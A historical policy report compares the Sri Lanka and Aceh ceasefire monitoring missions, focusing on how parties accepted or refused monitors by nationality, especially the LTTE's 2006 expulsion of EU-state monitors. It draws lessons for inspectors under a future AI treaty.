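# Rejecting ceasefire monitors by nationality: Sri Lanka, Aceh and the lessons for AI treaty inspectors

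## Two ceasefires and the monitors who watched them

The Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission (SLMM) and the Aceh Monitoring Mission (AMM) were unarmed international missions that each monitored an agreement between an Asian government and a separatist movement. The SLMM worked in Sri Lanka from 2002 to 2008 with monitors from the five Nordic countries. The AMM worked from 2005 to 2006 in Aceh, the Indonesian province at the northern end of Sumatra, with monitors from the European Union (EU), Norway, Switzerland and five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In 2006 the separatists in Sri Lanka, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), made the Swedish, Danish and Finnish monitors leave because the EU had put the LTTE on its list of terrorist organisations. In Aceh, the Indonesian government and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) accepted monitors of every nationality in the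 AMM until the mission ended.

Under any treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) that relied on foreign inspectors, a party could likewise refuse some of them because of their nationality. The two missions offer evidence on how such a refusal comes about and how it affects the work, although they operated in settings very different from a data centre.

### The war in Sri Lanka

*Pawns of Peace* (Sørbø, Goodhand and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation of Norway's peace efforts written for the Norwegian aid agency, traces the war to the decades after independence. Governments courted the Sinhala majority with policies on language, university places, state jobs and land that disadvantaged the Tamil minority. Tamil parties at first asked for a federal state, then in 1976 openly called for a separate one, Tamil Eelam, in the north and east of the island. Younger Tamils took up arms, and open war followed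 the anti-Tamil pogroms of July 1983. The LTTE defeated its Tamil rivals during the 1980s and declared itself the sole representative of the Tamil cause.

By 2002 the LTTE behaved much like a government. It controlled large stretches of territory, collected taxes, ran banks and flew its own flag. It had a navy, the Sea Tigers, and a fleet of merchant ships that brought in weapons. It also silenced Tamil dissenters by force and recruited children. In 2000 it captured the army's strategic base at Elephant Pass and pushed into the Jaffna peninsula, and in 2001 it attacked the country's only international airport. Neither side could defeat the other, so each came to treat the other as nearly a military equal.

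According to Sørbø and colleagues, the Sinhala south would tolerate a unitary state with limited devolution, while the LTTE demanded a separate state in all but name. Setting that dispute aside, Prime Minister Ranil Wickremesinghe and the LTTE's leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, signed the *Agreement on a Ceasefire* (2002), or Ceasefire Agreement, which Norwegian diplomats had brokered. It required both forces to hold their positions and stay at least 600 metres apart where front lines existed.

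### The war in Aceh

GAM began its insurgency for an independent Acehnese state in 1976. *Mission Not So Impossible* (Schulze 2007) lists the grievances behind it: Jakarta had repeatedly broken promises of autonomy, revenue from Aceh's natural gas flowed to the capital, and the security forces committed large-scale abuses while hunting GAM. *The EU mission in Aceh* (Braud and Grevi 2005) puts the death toll over the sixteen years from 1989 at 10,000, in a population of four million.

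GAM was always much smaller than the LTTE. It started with a couple of hundred fighters, and Braud and Grevi put its strength at about 1,000 armed combatants in the early 2000s. Two earlier accords failed, a "humanitarian pause" in 2000 and a cessation of hostilities in December 2002. The second collapsed in May 2003, when the government declared a military emergency in Aceh, according to the East-West Center, an American research institute. The offensive that followed wrecked GAM's shadow administration and disrupted its supply lines.

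Accounts differ on how close GAM came to defeat. A senior European Commission official told Schulze that another two or three months would have finished it, but that it would have come back and the government knew this. Braud and Grevi describe a movement that was weakened but not eradicated. On either account, GAM entered the talks as much the weaker side. The tsunami of December 2004 had devastated Aceh's coast and drawn the world's attention to the province, and Indonesia had just elected a president willing to negotiate. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, led five rounds of talks. On 15 August 2005 the parties met in Helsinki and signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2005), known as the Helsinki memorandum. GAM gave up its demand for independence in return for wide autonomy for Aceh, the right to form local political parties and a provincial share of 70 per cent of Aceh's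 oil and gas revenues.

This difference in strength affected the monitors from the first day. The LTTE held territory and could keep outsiders out of it. Human Rights Watch's *Sri Lanka* (2003), a report on political killings during the truce, records that the parties never agreed to a monitoring presence at the LTTE's main bases. GAM had no comparable territory, and it had agreed in the Helsinki memorandum that monitors could move freely throughout Aceh.

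### What the SLMM could do

The parties asked the SLMM to inquire into violations of the Ceasefire Agreement, act immediately on complaints and help settle the disputes behind them. A local committee in each of six districts handled problems first. The government and the LTTE each appointed two members, and an international monitor chaired. If the committee could not agree, the foreign monitors stepped in and could rule that one side had broken the truce. The SLMM reported to the Norwegian government, and the head of the mission had the final say on how to interpret the agreement.

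The head of mission had no procedure for dealing with a party that ignored a ruling. Norway had anticipated this. In the *Status of Mission Agreement* (2002), which set out the monitors' immunities and protection, Norway took on the task with the understanding that the mission's effect would depend on the parties' willingness to follow its recommendations. Under the agreement, the monitors wore plain clothes with an armlet and carried no weapons.

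The monitors could sometimes end a standoff through persuasion. In 2003 government troops surrounded a group of LTTE fighters north of the port of Trincomalee, where nobody had drawn an exact front line. The fighters threatened suicide, the army threatened to attack and the LTTE threatened to send reinforcements. According to Sørbø and colleagues, monitors arrived, negotiated a way out and escorted the fighters away. In total, the mission received 13,026 complaints and ruled 4,173 of them to be violations, 3,827 by the LTTE and 346 by the government. Those totals are a poor guide to which side did more damage because, as one head of mission pointed out, an air strike counted the same as the recruitment of one child.

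The SLMM also read its own mandate narrowly. By August 2003 local groups had counted at least 38 opponents of the LTTE killed or missing after abduction since the truce. A spokeswoman for the mission told Reuters that such murders were criminal cases for the police. Human Rights Watch objected that the Ceasefire Agreement banned assassinations and that only an investigation could establish whether a killing was political. This objection is hard to rebut from the agreement's text, though Human Rights Watch conceded that the mission could not conduct police-style inquiries.

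### What the AMM could do

The AMM's central job was to monitor GAM's disarmament and Indonesia's withdrawal of forces. GAM was to demobilise 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons. Indonesia was to withdraw every soldier and police officer it had sent in from outside the province, leaving 14,700 locally based troops and 9,100 police. The two sides would move in four matched stages between 15 September and 31 December 2005, so neither had to disarm or withdraw completely on trust. In each stage, GAM surrendered a batch of weapons, the AMM verified the batch, and Indonesia then pulled out a share of its forces.

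Braud and Grevi explain that GAM's fighters refused to surrender their weapons to Indonesian forces, so the EU had to widen its plan from watching the disarmament to carrying it out. Four mobile teams collected and destroyed the weapons. The AMM also monitored human rights, the return of GAM members to civilian life and the passage of a new law on Aceh's government, although the EU limited the human rights work to matters connected with the mission's other tasks.

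Disputes could go through three stages. The head of the AMM would first talk to the parties and issue a ruling, which they had agreed in advance to treat as binding. If that failed, the head would meet a senior representative of each side and rule again. If the dispute continued, Ahtisaari would make a binding ruling as chairman of the Crisis Management Initiative, the Finnish organisation behind the talks. The head of mission also decided disputed cases of amnesty. Indonesia and GAM accepted in the Helsinki memorandum that they could not veto the AMM's actions or control its operations.

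The AMM made rulings, whereas the SLMM reported, but the AMM had little power to enforce its rulings. Like the SLMM, it was unarmed, and it relied on the Indonesian government for its security. The parties had agreed no penalty for disobedience, except that GAM members who used a weapon would lose their amnesty. The AMM's advantage was that the parties were trading disarmament for withdrawals in stages, so a party that defied the monitors could expect the other side to hold back its next batch of weapons or its next withdrawal. The parties in Sri Lanka were making no such exchange. The SLMM was monitoring a standstill, and nobody had written down what would count as the end of its work.

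### Monitors, inspectors and three kinds of refusal

In this report, a monitor is someone whom outside states station in a country, with the consent of the parties to an agreement, to watch whether those parties keep it. An inspector checks a particular site, stock or set of records against a treaty's requirements, usually on a visit. The jobs overlap, since monitors from the Aceh Monitoring Mission (AMM) who counted rifles and cut them up were doing an inspector's work.

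A contributing state sends its nationals to serve in a mission or inspectorate. Norway was a contributing state in both Sri Lanka and Aceh, since it organised the SLMM and sent three monitors to Aceh. The five contributing states from Southeast Asia were Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. The Council of the European Union approved their participation through *Council Decision 2005/495/CFSP* (2005).

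When a monitor leaves because a party objects, the party may have done any of three quite different things, though the departure looks much the same in each case. Imagine a ceasefire mission with monitors from Chile, Ghana and Portugal.

In an individual refusal, a party rejects one named monitor. For example, rebels might accuse a Ghanaian officer of passing the location of a camp to the army. The officer would go home, Ghana would send a replacement, and the other Ghanaian monitors would carry on.

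A nationality refusal is a party's rejection of all monitors from a particular state or group of states. For example, if Portugal sold patrol boats to the government, the rebels might reject every Portuguese monitor, including one who joined the mission last week and had never heard of the sale. Portugal could not solve the problem by sending someone else, so the other contributing states, Chile and Ghana, would have to fill the gap, or the mission would have to find a new one.

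The government withdraws consent by giving notice that it will no longer accept any monitors. The mission then ends, and the Chileans, Ghanaians and Portuguese all leave.

In Sri Lanka, the parties rejected an individual monitor, then monitors of certain nationalities, and finally the whole mission. In October 2003 the authorities expelled one of the heads of the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission (SLMM), the retired general Tryggve Tellefsen, but the mission stayed. One of their complaints was that his mission had asked the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE) about a suspect ship that the navy wanted to intercept, and the ship had then turned round and vanished. In 2006 the LTTE refused monitors by nationality, demanding that every Swede, Dane and Finn leave the mission while the Norwegians and Icelanders stayed. In January 2008 the government ended the Ceasefire Agreement, which either party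 could do on 14 days' notice, and the whole mission left.

In practice, one kind of refusal can amount to another. A party that objects to one Portuguese monitor after another has refused a nationality without saying so, and a party that rejects every contributing state has withdrawn its consent, whatever it calls the decision. The SLMM could draw on only five states. The fewer states both sides will accept, the sooner refusing nationalities amounts to withdrawing consent.

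The AMM's departure falls under none of these headings. The EU extended the mission's first six-month mandate three times and withdrew it when the last extension expired. The table takes the start of the truce in Sri Lanka from the Norwegian announcement in Dawn's *Sri Lankan govt Tamil Tigers sign ceasefire accord* (2002), and the SLMM's last day from the mission's own *To the people of Sri Lanka; Thank you and farewell!* (2008). The December 2005 dates are those on which the EU's foreign policy chief welcomed each result, as listed in *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, an entry in the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix database.

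| Step | SLMM, Sri Lanka | AMM, Aceh |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement signed | 22 February 2002 | 15 August 2005 |
| Truce in force | 23 February 2002 | 15 August 2005 |
| First monitors | 7 March 2002 | 15 August 2005 (interim team) |
| Formal basis of the mission | 18 March 2002 (status agreement) | 9 September 2005 (EU decision) |
| Mission in place | 8 April 2002 (six district offices open) | 15 September 2005 (official start) |
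| Main event during the mission | 2006: monitors from three EU states leave | 19 December 2005: disarmament complete; 30 December 2005: troop withdrawal complete |
| End of mission | 16 January 2008 | 15 December 2006 |
| Time from signature to end | Almost six years | Sixteen months |

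## Agreeing on nationalities before the monitors arrive

The Sri Lankan ceasefire monitors came from five Nordic states, but no party to the ceasefire had originally asked for that. Sørbø and colleagues report that in early 2002 the government, the LTTE and India all wanted a small, unarmed mission with a weak mandate, supplied entirely by Norway. They opposed monitors from any major regional power, any EU member, and any NATO member other than Norway.

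India was not a party to the ceasefire, but Prime Minister Wickremesinghe had asked Norway from the outset to keep the Indian government informed. India had sent a peacekeeping force to the island after an accord with Sri Lanka in 1987, but the intervention ended badly, and in 1991 the LTTE assassinated the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi. The objection to regional powers ruled out Indian monitors.

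Norway's diplomats were already mediating between the parties, and they saw a danger in becoming both the only mediator and the only monitor. They kept the leading role but brought in Iceland first, and then Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Each addition broke at least one condition that the parties and India had set.

| State | EU member in 2002 | NATO member in 2002 | Condition it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
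| Norway | No | Yes | None |
| Iceland | No | Yes | No second NATO member |
| Denmark | Yes | Yes | No EU member; no second NATO member |
| Finland | Yes | No | No EU member |
| Sweden | Yes | No | No EU member |

The parties accepted all four additions before they signed the Ceasefire Agreement, since its article 3 assigned the monitoring to the five Nordic countries. Haste probably explains part of this, as Norway and the parties thought the opportunity would be brief and put momentum ahead of wider support. The first head of mission, the retired general Trond Furuhovde, arrived just over a week after the signing, and his staff worked at first from a hotel in Colombo. The parties also got the weak mission they had asked for. If they mainly wanted to stop strong outsiders from interfering, the mission's weakness may have mattered more to them than its staff's nationality.

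The LTTE later gave a simpler account of the choice. *Peace Hinges on Fate of Nordic Monitors* (Perera, 2006) reports that in July 2006 its political leader, S.P. Tamilselvan, argued that neutrality had been fundamental to choosing the Nordic countries. The LTTE did oppose EU members at first, but in 2002 it also objected to regional powers and NATO, which suggests a general wariness of powerful states and blocs. The EU had not yet listed the LTTE, and the LTTE went on to work with monitors from three EU states for four years.

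The government's consent was also incomplete, because President Chandrika Kumaratunga had never agreed to a monitoring mission, whatever its members' nationality. She belonged to a rival party of Wickremesinghe's and had invited Norway to mediate. Wickremesinghe's party and the Norwegians had judged that bringing her in would risk losing the agreement. By her account, Wickremesinghe came into her office after signing it and dropped it on her desk. She wrote to him to complain, among other things, that the Norwegians had overstepped their role by introducing a monitoring mission.

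Monitors from the EU states soon held important posts. On 5 June 2002 the Danish foreign ministry offered a retired lieutenant colonel six months in Colombo, setting up and running the operations room at the SLMM's headquarters. He accepted, he recalls in a memoir of the mission (Høegh-Guldberg (2023), in *Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission (SLMM)*). By the summer of 2006, according to Perera, 37 of the mission's 57 monitors came from Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Norway had widened the mission to protect its own position as mediator, but this filled almost two-thirds of the posts with nationals of states that would be compromised once the EU listed the LTTE.

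The SLMM's wider membership did not really separate the mediator from the monitor either, because Norway still led both the mediation and the monitoring. In the winter of 2002–03 the army's commander in Jaffna, Sarath Fonseka, proposed easing the High Security Zones, the areas around military bases from which the army had displaced civilians, but only as the LTTE disarmed. The SLMM responded with a statement on the importance of keeping the two forces in balance. The LTTE then walked out of the joint committee that was discussing the zones, and Norway, as mediator, had to deal with the damage.

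### The plan to widen the mission again

In August 2005 a sniper, whom most observers believed to be from the LTTE, killed Sri Lanka's foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar. A month later the EU stopped receiving LTTE delegations and announced that it was considering a ban on the group. Norway's foreign ministry concluded that a ban would hurt the chances of peace and Norway's work as facilitator, and it drew up seven lines of action. Sørbø and colleagues found in the ministry's archives that one of these was to bring more countries into the SLMM and appoint a head of mission who was not Norwegian.

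The proposal addressed the suspicion among many Sinhalese and Muslims that Norway was appeasing the LTTE, since a head from another country would be harder to accuse. But in the status agreement of March 2002, which the peace agreements database PA-X reproduces, Norway and Sri Lanka had limited recruitment to citizens of the Nordic countries. Unless the two governments amended it, a head who was not Norwegian had to be Danish, Finnish, Swedish or Icelandic, and all of those countries except Iceland were in the EU.

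The mission got its non-Norwegian head, the Swedish general Ulf Henricsson. But its members still came from the same five Nordic states in June 2006, according to Lanka Business Online. Norway had put an EU national in charge just as the EU was moving towards the listing. The ministry had foreseen that a ban would harm Norway's role. A head from Iceland, which is outside the EU, would have avoided the difficulty, but Iceland has no army and so had few retired generals to offer.

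In January 2006 Fernando reported in a Colombo newspaper, in *Revamping the monitoring role*, that Sri Lanka's new president, Mahinda Rajapaksa, had told leaders of the JHU, a party of Buddhist monks, that he would ask Norway to step down as monitor. He would add "moderate" Asian countries that both sides accepted as neutral. He also wanted a new clause in the status agreement that would allow a country to be replaced for partiality or incapability.

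So the government was considering a formal power to refuse particular nationalities four months before the EU listing, with Norway in mind. Nothing came of the plan. Rajapaksa kept Norway as facilitator because, in the view of Sørbø and colleagues, he had no workable alternative. But he did not drop the objection, and when the LTTE demanded that the EU monitors leave, the government announced that it would oppose any return to a Norwegian head of mission, according to Dawn's *Norway meeting to discuss Sri Lanka*. Between them, the two parties had now objected to a head from every Nordic country except Iceland.

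### Aceh's first foreign monitors

Indonesia and GAM had tried foreign monitors once before the AMM, under the cessation of hostilities of December 2002. The mediator was the Henry Dunant Centre in Geneva, which had never worked in Indonesia before it took up Aceh. According to *Reconfiguring politics* (Aguswandi and Large, 2008), some members of the Indonesian government found it acceptable because it was a private Swiss agency. GAM and Indonesian officers sat together on a Joint Security Committee, which sent out joint monitoring teams. The European Commission paid for the monitoring.

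Some of the foreigners came from Southeast Asia. Feith (2007), the Dutch official who headed the AMM, mentions in *The Aceh Peace Process* that a small number of the AMM's Southeast Asian monitors had served in Aceh under the 2002 agreement. This does not establish how many Southeast Asians served under that agreement or which other nationalities served with them.

Aguswandi and Large describe how the army and GAM both demanded money and loyalty from members of the first monitoring teams. When GAM would not give up its demand for independence, the Indonesian military began to encourage demonstrations against the international monitors, according to an account on the website Tamil Nation. In April 2003, after organised protests and an arson attack, teams withdrew from their posts. GAM's fighters also had a grievance, because some of them had come down from the hills and shown their faces during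 the truce, and the security forces arrested or attacked them once it collapsed.

None of these accounts links the hostility to the monitors' nationality. The army was undermining a truce it no longer wanted, and monitors from any country would have been in its way. GAM's problem was that the monitors could not protect anyone when the truce failed.

Ahtisaari's staff reviewed the 2002–2003 talks, consulted people who had taken part and tried to avoid the weaknesses of the agreement that had failed, according to the International Crisis Group's *Aceh* (2005), a briefing published on the day of the Helsinki signing. One change was that a coalition of states with some leverage over the parties led the monitoring, instead of a non-governmental organisation. Feith counts this among the reasons for the AMM's success. A few of the same Southeast Asian monitors returned, and they succeeded with government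 backing after failing under a private sponsor. This supports Feith's view only weakly, because by then GAM had given up its demand for independence and the Indonesian government wanted the agreement to hold.

### What Indonesia and GAM would accept

The parties discussed who should monitor a new agreement in the second round of the Helsinki talks, from 21 to 23 February 2005. The day after it ended, Meeri-Maria Jaarva of Ahtisaari's office briefed American and British diplomats. US Embassy Helsinki's *Aceh Talks* (2005), the cable on that conversation, contains the clearest record of the opening positions. Both parties agreed that they needed military as well as civilian monitors. Indonesia proposed that ASEAN do the job. Ahtisaari thought ASEAN "would not be credible enough" for GAM and suggested ASEAN and the EU together. He had already mentioned the idea to Javier Solana, the EU's foreign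 policy chief, and he left both parties to think it over.

The parties were still looking for a suitable monitoring body in the third round of talks in April, Feith writes. In June, after the fourth round, Vice-President Jusuf Kalla said that ASEAN would do any monitoring and that the EU would have only observer status. Jakarta had ruled out the UN, the World Socialist Web Site (2005) reported.

Indonesia excluded the UN because of East Timor. It had annexed the territory in the 1970s, and in 1999 the East Timorese voted for independence in a UN-sponsored referendum. Many Indonesian officials believed that UN involvement, and the international attention it brought, had led to the loss of the province. Aceh also had a separatist movement, and Aguswandi and Large describe a long-standing habit in Jakarta of linking separatism with foreign subversion. UN monitors in Aceh would have looked to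 such officials like the start of the same process.

According to Schulze, the Indonesian government also objected to a purely European mission, which raised a milder form of the same worry. Monitors from ASEAN were easier to accept because its members were neighbours with a tradition of staying out of one another's internal affairs.

That tradition was a drawback for GAM, which had long tried to bring foreign governments into the dispute. Its founder, Hasan di Tiro, had appealed to the UN on the grounds that the Dutch had annexed Aceh unlawfully in 1873. But when most of the world backed Indonesia's offensive in 2003, GAM learned that it had much less foreign support than it had thought. At the Helsinki talks, its delegates feared that the Indonesian army would ignore whatever the government signed, and they hoped that the army's ties to the American military would help hold it to an agreement.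 GAM therefore had good reason to want monitors from states that Indonesia could not easily ignore. A European Commission official similarly told Schulze that the EU contributed trust and weight. Still, the evidence of GAM's preferences on nationality is indirect. The remark about ASEAN's credibility was Ahtisaari's estimate of GAM's reaction, which his assistant passed on to diplomats.

Braud and Grevi add that a mission of ASEAN neighbours alone was politically sensitive, though they do not explain for whom. It may have been sensitive for GAM, given its doubts, or for Indonesia, because some of the neighbours were close to the conflict. GAM had members living in Malaysia, and in October 2004 Kalla's envoys had met two of them in Kuala Lumpur and signed a secret nine-point agreement. A Malaysian monitor would come from a state that had housed some of the rebels, and Indonesia might have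 been uneasy about relying only on monitors from countries with such ties. This is a guess, however, and Indonesia's own proposal in February counts against it, unless Jakarta expected to choose among ASEAN's members.

The solution was to use both groups. The EU sent a team to Aceh at the end of June with the parties' consent. It called the trip an "assessment mission" because "fact-finding mission", though more accurate, might have upset Indonesian officials while the deal was still open. At the end of July the Jakarta Post's *EU monitors arrive in Aceh, prep for peace process* (2005) named the five Southeast Asian contributors and gave the mission's expected size as 300, with about 200 from the EU. Planners from both organisations met in Jakarta on 1 and 2 August and agreed on about 220 monitors, 120 of them from EU states. The EU would lead, and ASEAN would name the principal deputy head.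 According to Schulze, the mission had 125 European and 93 ASEAN monitors in its first months, which made the European share 57 per cent, down from about two-thirds in the newspaper's forecast.

Contributing states had to consent as well, and several EU governments were reluctant. Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands and France argued for the mission. Most others kept quiet or preferred to spend the money in the Balkans or Africa, which were closer and more urgent to them. Braud and Grevi date the turning point to 26 July, when Solana told the member states' representatives that the EU had to deploy and that he had found a way to pay for it. If he had failed, Indonesia and GAM would have been three weeks from the signing with an agreed mission but without its leading contributor.

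Some Indonesian politicians attacked the mission as soon as they read the agreement. Sutradara Gintings, an opposition legislator, complained that foreigners "we don't know" would make rulings that Indonesia could not veto. A retired general, Kiki Syahnakrie, asked who could guarantee that East Timor would not happen again. Foreign Minister Hassan Wirayuda answered that the monitors were in Aceh because Indonesia had invited them, according to the Jakarta Post's *Criticism mounts against Aceh foreign monitors* (2005). The critics objected to the monitors' powers and to foreigners in general, but in that report neither Gintings nor Syahnakrie asked for any particular nationality to be removed.

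Both parties could have objected on historical grounds to the head of the AMM, Pieter Feith, who was Dutch. The Netherlands had conquered Aceh in a war of some thirty years, and Indonesia had later fought the Dutch for its independence. Di Tiro's whole legal case started from the Dutch conquest. They both accepted Feith nevertheless. The conquest was about a century old by then, and the Netherlands had no dispute with either party that the monitors might have to judge.

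### Sweden in Aceh

Sweden is a harder case because its connection with GAM was still active. Di Tiro had left Aceh in 1979 and set up a government in exile in Stockholm. GAM considered him Aceh's rightful head of state, and he and his prime minister, Malik Mahmud, were still living in Sweden during the Helsinki talks, according to a July 2005 report by the Asia-Pacific solidarity network APSN (2005).

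The exiles had real authority over the war. Each of GAM's seventeen regional commanders had his own contact with them. The exiles also received a regular share of the taxes that GAM collected in Aceh, which they spent on diplomacy and arms. The government tried to tempt GAM's military commander, Muzakkir Manaf, into a separate deal, but one source told the International Crisis Group that the exiles would have replaced him if he had accepted. If Indonesia had wanted a reason to refuse Swedish monitors, it could have argued that Sweden had let the leaders of an armed rebellion live and work on its territory for a quarter of a century, and that a Swede could not be expected to judge the rebellion fairly.

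Sweden also gave the mission more than any other country did. The AMM had a budget of about €15 million, and the EU's common fund could cover only €9 million of it. Seven member states gave around €5 million in equipment and services. Sweden provided more than €4 million of that, over a quarter of the whole budget. The help mattered most at the start, when the EU was so short of money that it asked members of the advance team to bring €7,000 each in cash. A team from the Swedish Rescue Services Agency provided the logistics to get the mission running and then supported the whole operation.

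Neither party appears to have objected to Sweden. Accounts by Schulze and by Braud and Grevi describe the setting up of the mission in detail, including Indonesia's dislike of a purely European force and the care EU officials took in naming a single visit. Neither account of that period mentions a complaint about Sweden. Accounts this detailed would probably have mentioned an objection to the largest donor in kind, although Indonesian officials could have raised one privately and dropped it.

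GAM had no reason to object to monitors from the country that sheltered its leaders. Indonesia stayed silent partly because the exiles in Sweden had become useful to it. The nine-point agreement of October 2004 had left them out, and it fell apart within weeks. GAM's representative in Malaysia denied that anyone had authorised the two men who signed it, and di Tiro warned his commanders against Indonesian offers. When Kalla's envoys then visited senior GAM prisoners, the prisoners told them to talk to the leaders in Sweden first. The government did so a few weeks later in Helsinki. By the time it considered Swedish monitors, it had spent six months negotiating with men who lived in Stockholm. Because they lived there, the government had been able to find them and reach a deal that GAM's fighters would obey.

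Indonesia also wanted GAM's first handover of weapons to happen on time, and without Swedish logistics the monitors might have arrived too late for it. Sweden's role may also have made its participation easier to accept, since much of its contribution was in transport and equipment, while the mission's senior posts went to other nationalities. The head of the mission was Dutch, his three deputies were Thai, Finnish and Italian, and a Finn ran the disarmament teams.

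In 2006, the LTTE rejected Swedish monitors, while both parties in Aceh accepted them even though Sweden had sheltered one party's leaders for 25 years.

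## How the LTTE removed three nationalities in 2006

In September 2005 the EU announced that it would not receive LTTE delegations "until further notice", Agence Europe reported in *EU plans to include Tamil Tigers on list of terrorist organisations* (2005). The refusal first affected the LTTE's travel. When Norway brought the parties together in Geneva in February 2006, the LTTE's delegates came on national visas from Switzerland and Norway, which restricted their travel elsewhere in Europe, according to the Colombo journalist Senanayake in *EU ban won't affect SLMM activities*.

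The announcement changed nothing for the monitors. Early in 2006 Norway consulted both parties and then invited all the Nordic states in the mission to propose a new head (Norwegian Government, 2006). It appointed Henricsson, the Swedish general, who took over on 1 April. The LTTE could have asked during those consultations for someone from outside the EU, but Norway did not mention any such request.

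### The memo and the listing

Henricsson had held the post for less than three weeks when he signed a memo on 18 April 2006 arguing against an EU listing of the LTTE. Canada had banned the group eight days earlier. According to Sørbø and colleagues, he warned of immediate harm to the SLMM and a faster slide into violence. In August he told the news agency AFP that the memo's seven points had been a worst case, and that all seven had come true. He complained that the EU had not read the memo carefully and had made its decision in the "cafes of Brussels", according to Lanka Business Online's *Departing ceasefire monitor chief slams EU in gloomy Sri Lanka outlook*.

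He was right about the mission. His claim about the violence is harder to accept, because much of the violence came before the listing. Fighting had surged since December 2005, and on 25 April 2006, a week after he signed the memo and a month before the EU acted, a suicide bomber tried to kill Sarath Fonseka, by then the head of the army, at army headquarters in Colombo. The listing may have made matters worse, but the truce was already failing.

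Finland, Denmark and Sweden worried that the listing would affect their work on the ground, so they were among the last EU members to accept it, on 18 May. Some diplomats expected no disruption. One told Senanayake in May that the Finnish, Danish and Swedish monitors would go on investigating violations as usual, since they worked under a "white flag" and did not represent their countries. Norway warned that a ban would do harm, mainly to the monitoring mission, but did not try to influence the EU's decision. In public, its minister for international development, Erik Solheim, said only that the ban would not affect Norway, which was not a party to the EU's list.

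The United States and the Sri Lankan government were both urging the EU to act, as AFP reported in Lanka Business Online's *EU puts Sri Lanka's Tamil rebels on terror list* (2006). The LTTE hurt its own case on 11 May, when its Sea Tigers attacked navy vessels carrying ceasefire monitors and seventeen troops died. Henricsson, the Swedish head of mission, responded by ruling that the LTTE had no rights at sea, which infuriated Tamilselvan, the head of its political wing. The LTTE was therefore quarrelling with Henricsson before the EU listed it. That may have hardened its attitude, though refusing Henricsson alone would have been enough to settle the quarrel.

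EU ministers adopted the listing on 29 May, at a meeting on competition issues. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 29 May 2006* (2006) lists the LTTE as number 17 of 28 organisations. The listing froze the LTTE's funds, banned people from providing it with money or financial services, and provided for cooperation between the member states' police and courts. It did not limit the monitors' work. In a declaration two days later, the European Union (2006) promised to keep talking to the LTTE where this might help the peace process, and called on all parties to respect the monitors' role and physical safety. As far as the EU was concerned, its nationals could stay as monitors, but they could not do their job without the LTTE's cooperation.

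Norway later said it would need six months to bring the mission back to full strength if the EU monitors left. Eight months passed between the EU's first warning and the listing, and Norway's foreign ministry had considered adding countries to the mission at the start of that period. But an early search would have been awkward, because countries outside the Nordic group needed both parties' consent, and asking for it would have shown the LTTE that Norway expected the ban to go through and was ready to work around it.

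### The meeting in Oslo

Solheim had already invited both parties to Oslo for 8 and 9 June because of the coming ban, according to The Sunday Times' *Govt, LTTE coy to talk in Oslo*. Both sent delegations, but the delegations never met. Norway blamed the LTTE, saying it had accepted the arrangements and then objected after arriving. The LTTE replied that it had come to discuss the monitors with Norway and had never agreed to meet the government. According to its account, reproduced in Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *The Oslo Talks* (2006), the LTTE offered a meeting between the heads of the two peace secretariats. The government's delegates insisted on seeing Tamilselvan and left at midday on the first day.

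In a statement on 8 June, reproduced in full in Tamilnation's *Norway sends 5 point questionaire to Sri Lanka, and LTTE* (2006), Norway disclosed that the LTTE would no longer accept monitors from any state that had listed it, whether separately or through membership of an international organisation. The LTTE had therefore refused these monitors almost two weeks before it formally presented the demand to Norway's ambassador on 21 June. The failure of the talks drew attention away from this more important news.

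The refusal covered 37 of the SLMM's 57 monitors: 11 Danes, a similar number of Finns and about 15 Swedes. That left 20 from Norway and Iceland.

The LTTE gave its reasons in a communiqué on 9 June, writing that the EU's action had created "serious apprehension" about the impartiality of people from EU states, or at least about how impartial they would seem. Tamilselvan took a milder line with reporters that afternoon, after meeting Henricsson and Norway's special envoy, Jon Hanssen-Bauer. He thanked the three countries' monitors for their work and said that the LTTE had no objection to talking to them but could not accept their "adjudicating critical matters on the ground".

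This was probably the best chance for a compromise in the episode. The mission might have kept its 37 EU monitors for patrols, office work and contact with local people, and left the rulings to Norwegians and Icelanders. Henricsson would have had to step aside, because as head of mission he made the final rulings. But Norway does not appear to have pursued the idea, and Tamilselvan may only have been softening a refusal the LTTE's leaders had already decided on.

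Norway instead asked each side for written answers to five questions by 20 June. Three were about their commitment to the ceasefire, to a Norwegian-led mission and to the monitors' safety. The fourth was whether the parties would amend article 3.5 of the Ceasefire Agreement, which limited recruitment to the Nordic countries, so that the mission could stay at its current size. The fifth was whether they would protect the existing monitors during a six-month transition. On 12 June Hanssen-Bauer told foreign diplomats that Norway and Iceland could not do the work alone. According to the US Embassy in Oslo's *Sri Lanka Talks Disintegrate in Oslo* (2006), he said that the parties could either accept a smaller mission, which would jeopardise its work, or let other countries send monitors.

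The LTTE had already written in its communiqué that its concerns could be met without amending the agreement. Whether or not it had the right to remove monitors, that position was reasonable if removing them was the only aim, since a mission of Norwegians and Icelanders was still Nordic. But with article 3.5 unchanged, Norway could recruit replacements only from Norway and Iceland.

### One month's notice

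Shortly before the demand, S. Puleedevan, the head of the LTTE's peace secretariat, told Reuters that the LTTE could give the monitors a "100 percent security guarantee" (The Daily Star, 2006). On 21 June Norway's ambassador, Hans Brattskar, travelled to the LTTE's headquarters in Kilinochchi and argued hard for keeping the mission as it was. Tamilselvan refused, saying the leadership had decided. Brattskar warned of immediate and dramatic consequences and asked for six months to make the change. The LTTE gave him one month from 28 June, when the Nordic states were due to meet. Tamilselvan also asked him to thank the three countries on the LTTE's behalf, according to Rediff's *EU must exit peace process* (2006).

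Brattskar briefed other ambassadors on the meeting the next day, according to the US Embassy in Colombo's *Norwegians Running Out of Steam, EU Monitors to Leave in 30 Days* (2006). He said a mission of 20 could not do the job and it would be difficult at best to find new countries acceptable to both parties. "Who would want to sign up?" he asked. He then went to Norway for a month's leave. The American embassy commented that it had not seen the Norwegians so negative in three years.

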